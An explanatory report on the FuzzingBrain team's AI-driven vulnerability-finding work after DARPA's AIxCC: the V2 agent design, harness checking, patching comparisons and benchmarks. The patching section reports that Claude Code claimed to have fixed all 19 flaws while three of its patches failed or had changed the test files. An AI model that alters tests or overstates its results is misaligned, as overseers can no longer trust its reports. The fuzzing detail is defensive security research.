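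Such faults were probably harder to find because AI wrote more than 90% of FuzzingBrain's code, mostly through the code editor Cursor. This let a small academic team build a system of about 50,000 lines of Go and 50,000 of Python in a short time. But Sheng and colleagues write that debugging was significantly harder because they didn't know the code as well as if they had written it themselves. They don't blame AI for the missing parameter or any other particular bug, and people make the same mistakes.

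Other teams had such problems too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy decided how well the systems did. Trail of Bits and Theori also stopped scoring partway through, and Team Atlanta built most of its lead after that, largely by continuing to run. So FuzzingBrain's halt doesn't by itself explain why it finished behind Trail of Bits and Theori. It is impossible to know whether it would have overtaken them with two more days.

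Huang, Sheng and Xu co-wrote that study with Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta and others, so both the winners and the fourth-placed team had a stake in its conclusions. However, it is based on the organizers' own scores and records, and FuzzingBrain had the lowest patch accuracy of the five teams in the table.

The study also suggests that the team gave up some fairly easy points. The conventional fuzzer found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C, and many flaws that basic techniques could handle appeared in the contest's later phases. FuzzingBrain ran only one fuzzing tool, and the team acknowledges it probably missed PoVs by not adding others. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that only applied the basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three.

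## What has his group done since, and what does he say about AI?

After the final, Huang's group gave fuzzing a bigger role in its system and put much more work into checking the models' findings. It also began measuring how much its specialized designs add to a good general-purpose model, with mixed results. Huang wrote all the group's papers discussed here with his students, so they aren't statements of his personal views.

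### FuzzingBrain V2

*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign built from agents, which are language models that choose and use tools in a loop until they finish a task. The new system focuses on finding flaws and producing inputs that trigger them and, unlike V1, doesn't write patches.

A model that examines a whole function at once may focus on one pattern and overlook others, and a model that has to name an exact line often gets the number wrong. V2's models instead record a "suspicious point", a structured note that names the function and the type of flaw and locates the flaw by the branches and calls around it. In the paper's example, from a library for PNG images, the code in the "else" branch of one check copies a row of the image without making sure that the destination is large enough.

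For a full scan, V2 works as follows:

1. A model reads the harness and divides the code it can reach into at most five features, such as the parsing of one part of a file format.
2. A second model examines the functions one at a time and records suspicious points. Its instructions tell it to report doubtful cases.
3. A verifier agent checks whether the harness's input can reach each point and whether the code's existing protections work. It rejects a point only when it is certain.
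4. Another agent writes Python code that produces three test inputs per attempt. After 15 attempts it can also trace which functions an input caused to run.
5. One fuzzer explores the code broadly from the start. Another runs the inputs written for each suspicious point and mutates the ones that fail.

V2 counts a flaw only if some input makes the program crash at that point every time. The verifier's false alarms therefore use some computing time but never reach a maintainer. The rule also excludes logical flaws that no sanitizer can detect.

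### How much better is it?

The researchers tested V2 on the 40 planted C and C++ flaws from the AIxCC final. It triggered 36. Team Atlanta, which won the final, triggered 29, and V1 triggered 14. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, triggered 26 with up to two hours of human guidance per challenge.

V2's lead over the competition teams is weak evidence for its design. The researchers gave it the right combination of harness and sanitizer for each flaw, while the teams' systems had to cover every combination. V2 found the flaw in the video decoder dav1d, for example, which V1 could not have triggered in the final because the team had turned off the necessary sanitizer. V2 also used newer models, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 series, and its designers could study the competition's flaws in advance. The teams' systems had to run unattended for almost six days, and V1 submitted nothing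 after the fourth day. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode, program manager Andrew Carney said the scoreboard accurately reflected how the systems did in the contest, but not their potential or even their current capability.

Many of the flaws could also be found without a language model. The conventional fuzzer in the study by Zhang and colleagues found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C, more than twice V1's total. V2's broad fuzzer, which starts from inputs that a model writes, found 21 of the 36. Much of the improvement over V1 may therefore come from fuzzing properly.

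The comparison with Claude Code is fairer because both systems used Claude 4.5 models and the researchers gave both the right harness and sanitizer. V2 could spend up to four hours on a full scan, twice as long as Claude Code, but it had no human help. It found ten more flaws than Claude Code, which suggests that its specialized design was useful.

Sheng and colleagues also removed one component at a time to see what each contributed. The times below are averages for the flaws each version found.

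| Version of V2 | Flaws found | Minutes per flaw, delta scans | Minutes per flaw, full scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 36 | 12 | 18 |
| No broad fuzzer | 35 | 24 | 31 |
| No verifier | 30 | 38 | Most scans timed out |
| No division into features | 29 | 12 | 48 |
| No run-time analysis tools | 28 | 25 | 27 |
| No fuzzing aimed at suspicious points | 19 | 2 | 2 |

The last row probably overstates the value of mutating failed inputs, because the same fuzzer also runs the inputs that the models write for each suspicious point. Removing the fuzzer disables most of the models' work too.

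The run-time tools mattered most on difficult flaws. The complete system found nine of the 12 flaws that the researchers classed as hard, but it found only one without those tools. In one hard flaw, the program looks up the seconds of a timestamp in a table with 60 entries, numbered 0 to 59. A leap second has the number 60, so the program reads past the end of the table. However, it accepts only certain leap seconds that really occurred. Tracing showed the agent that its inputs were not reaching the vulnerable function. It then tried historical leap seconds until one worked, after 127 iterations in all.

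V2 missed three of the hard flaws. One required several coordinated inputs, and V2 assumes a single input is enough. While looking for the second, it found a similar, shallower bug and stopped. The third depended on the program being in a state that static analysis couldn't reconstruct.

Evidence from outside the group also supports combining models with fuzzing. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google uses on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the tool based on a language model found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of only 25%. In a separate experiment, the overlap was about 60%, but each approach could still find many flaws that the other could not.

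### Flaws in working software

The V2 paper gives two different counts of the previously unknown flaws that the system found in open-source projects. The abstract reports 29 in 12 projects and says maintainers confirmed and fixed all of them. The body reports 41 in 19 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 26 and fixed 23. The second set is easier to check because the paper lists the flaws by project, and the rows add up to those totals. But some rows look out of date. Three flaws in the PDF library PDFBox appear as unconfirmed, although FuzzingBrain, as the team now calls itself, had listed all three as fixed in February 2026, three months before the paper appeared.

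The team's own totals are higher. In February it had reported 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43. By an update later that spring, FuzzingBrain had filed 103 in 56 projects, with 70 confirmed. Many of these flaws came from writing new harnesses and then running a conventional fuzzer, often for more than 20 hours per target, so the totals don't measure V2 alone.

One of V2's finds shows why new harnesses are useful. The text-conversion library simdutf, which the JavaScript platform Node.js uses, has a "safe" conversion function that lets the caller set the size of the output buffer. The existing harness called only the standard version, with plenty of space for the output, so it could not expose an overflow in the safe one. V2 wrote a harness that supplied very small buffers and confirmed an overflow within 12 minutes. The maintainers fixed it within a week.

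### Checking the harness first

A badly written harness can also produce false alarms, because its own mistakes may cause crashes that look like faults in the library. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which up to 94% of crash reports were false. When the group asked the maintainers of 50 projects about working together on AI-generated harnesses, 58% never replied and some refused. Their main worry was a flood of false reports like those earlier automated tools had sent them.

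The paper presents QuartetFuzz, a system that writes harnesses and checks four requirements before fuzzing begins:

- The harness's own code must be free of bugs.
- It must call the library's functions in the way the library expects, for example in the right order.
- It should go through the library's public functions, so that any crash could also happen in real use.
- It must lead to code where memory errors are a real possibility.

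The first two requirements are the hardest to check by reading the code, so an agent also picks the rules its harness seems most likely to break, writes an input to test each one, and rewrites the harness if a test fails.

The researchers first used these checks to audit 586 harnesses that Google's OSS-Fuzz service was already running for 70 projects. They reported 53 faulty harnesses or parts of harnesses. Maintainers confirmed 45 of these and had merged 35 of the repairs. One harness for the encryption library OpenSSL called functions in the wrong order. Once the system corrected it, the harness exposed a memory error that had been in OpenSSL for over 25 years.

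The group then had QuartetFuzz write new harnesses for 23 projects and sent 42 bug reports to maintainers, who fixed or confirmed 29 and rejected two. The paper gives a false-positive rate of 4.8% (two out of 42), which counts the 11 undecided reports as correct. Among the 31 decided reports, the rate is 6.5%, still far below the 94% in earlier work.

In the spring of 2026 the group turned to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. According to FuzzingBrain, it generated 472 harnesses for 58 of Chromium's libraries in two weeks and reported 30 flaws. The group's checks kept another 52 crashes from being reported to maintainers. In the AIxCC final, by contrast, almost half of the team's submissions were wrong.

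### Do specialized systems still help?

The group's own patching design did worse than a general-purpose agent. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on 19 Java flaws from AIxCC. Each system received the code change that had introduced the flaw and an input that triggered it. A patch counted as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests.

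| Design | Patched with GPT-5 | Patched with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FuzzingBrain's fixed sequence of steps | 12 | 10 |
| One agent with patching tools | 12 | 13 |
| Several specialized agents | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Code | Not tested | 16 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that Claude Code did best because it was freer to explore the code and change its plan. It also used far more tokens, the units of text that determine the price of using a model. With only 19 flaws, a difference of one or two between designs means little, but Claude Code's lead over the FuzzingBrain workflow on the same model is large enough to take seriously.

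Claude Code reported success on all 19 flaws, but when the researchers ran the full tests, they found that three of its patches either failed or had changed the test files. In one case, an endless loop in the program ZooKeeper, it had stopped before testing its patch on every input that triggered the flaw. Even the best of the four designs therefore still needs an outside check.

These results are consistent with V2's lead over Claude Code. A system that patches a known flaw starts with a crash and a recent code change, so it has much less to search through than one that has to find the flaw. Specialized tools may be more useful for the harder task of finding flaws.

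The group also measures models more directly, using a public leaderboard it set up after the final with about 40 challenges from the competition's exhibition rounds. FuzzingBrain describes running one model at a time inside a simplified version of V1, with the right harness and one hour per challenge. A PoV earns two points and a patch earns six. Using the same setup makes the models easy to compare, but a strong model's score also depends on how well V1's strategies suit it.

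*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, from August 2026, drops those strategies. Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026) give a model a project's source code, a harness and a few basic tools, and ask for as many different crashes as possible in 30 minutes or 100 turns. The 77 challenges come from 43 projects, and each challenge contains at least one known flaw. Earlier benchmarks typically gave credit only for the known flaw, but this one also accepts others. A crash must recur in three runs to count. The benchmark identifies each crash by its error type and up to three function names, so it can count one flaw twice if the program reaches it by different routes.

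| Model | Challenges with a crash | Score out of 579 | Total model cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60 | 196 | $193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 156 | $253 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 58 | $43 |

All three models failed to crash the same 13 challenges. The benchmark bases difficulty on these models' results and gives the most points for challenges that none of them could crash, so 195 of the 579 points were out of reach by definition. This is partly why the models look weaker by score than by crash count. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method is circular and plan to base difficulty on more models.

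Opus 4.8 might also have done better if it had searched longer. It often stopped early, using a median of 51 turns despite instructions to search thoroughly, and Sonnet 4.6 beat it on the easier challenges. The results cover only three models from one company, so the 13 unsolved challenges don't mark a general limit on what AI can find. The group plans to expand the benchmark to 1,000 challenges.

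### Huang's public statements

Huang has said little in public about AI in general, and apparently nothing about AI alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation. His own clearest statements are two sets of remarks to his university.

In 2019 he told Texas A&M Engineering that software is "like the foundation of many applications we care about today". He named machine learning, cybersecurity and cloud computing as examples, and said that a problem in the foundation affects every layer above.

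In 2024, Huang told Texas A&M Engineering that AI would drive advances in areas such as healthcare and finance, and that students who learned to use it well would be highly valuable in the workforce.

His team's talk at DEF CON in August 2025 went into more detail. Huang is the first of four people named on the slides, so the slides are probably a good guide to his views, though they don't attribute opinions to individuals. They describe language models as "already super good" at finding and patching vulnerabilities, and their rate of improvement as dramatic.

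The team supported this with its test of eight commercial models on 19 delta scans. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 matched Sonnet 4, finding 18 of the flaws and patching all 19. OpenAI's o3-pro and o4-mini also found 18 but patched only 16 and 15. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 found 15 and patched 11, and only GPT-4o did worse. These were strong results for 2025, but delta scans are usually easier than full scans, and the test was already too easy to separate the best models.

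The second judgment was that building a reliable system around the models is "actually very hard". Huang, Sheng and colleagues blamed race conditions, limits on how often they could call the models, and long conversations that led the models to make more things up. The results of the final support this judgment. Several models patched every flaw in the 19-challenge test, but fewer than a quarter of FuzzingBrain's patches in the competition were correct.

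The team put considerable effort into open models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, but said that its evaluations "could not justify the switch". It also found that fine-tuning them would take too long. The only comparison on the slides is the small Nginx test, which was limited to locating flaws and is weak evidence even about the open models of 2025. Open models also came up when the team discussed the importance of local models in an interview with CTF Radiooo shortly before the final results.

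The slides also list what the field should do next, and the group has since worked on much of it. The team wanted a standard benchmark for models, which led to the leaderboard, and systems that could handle code without a harness, which QuartetFuzz makes possible. It also called for stronger patch validation than checking known PoVs and running a project's tests. The group has made less visible progress on this, and its 2026 patching study still relied on those two checks.
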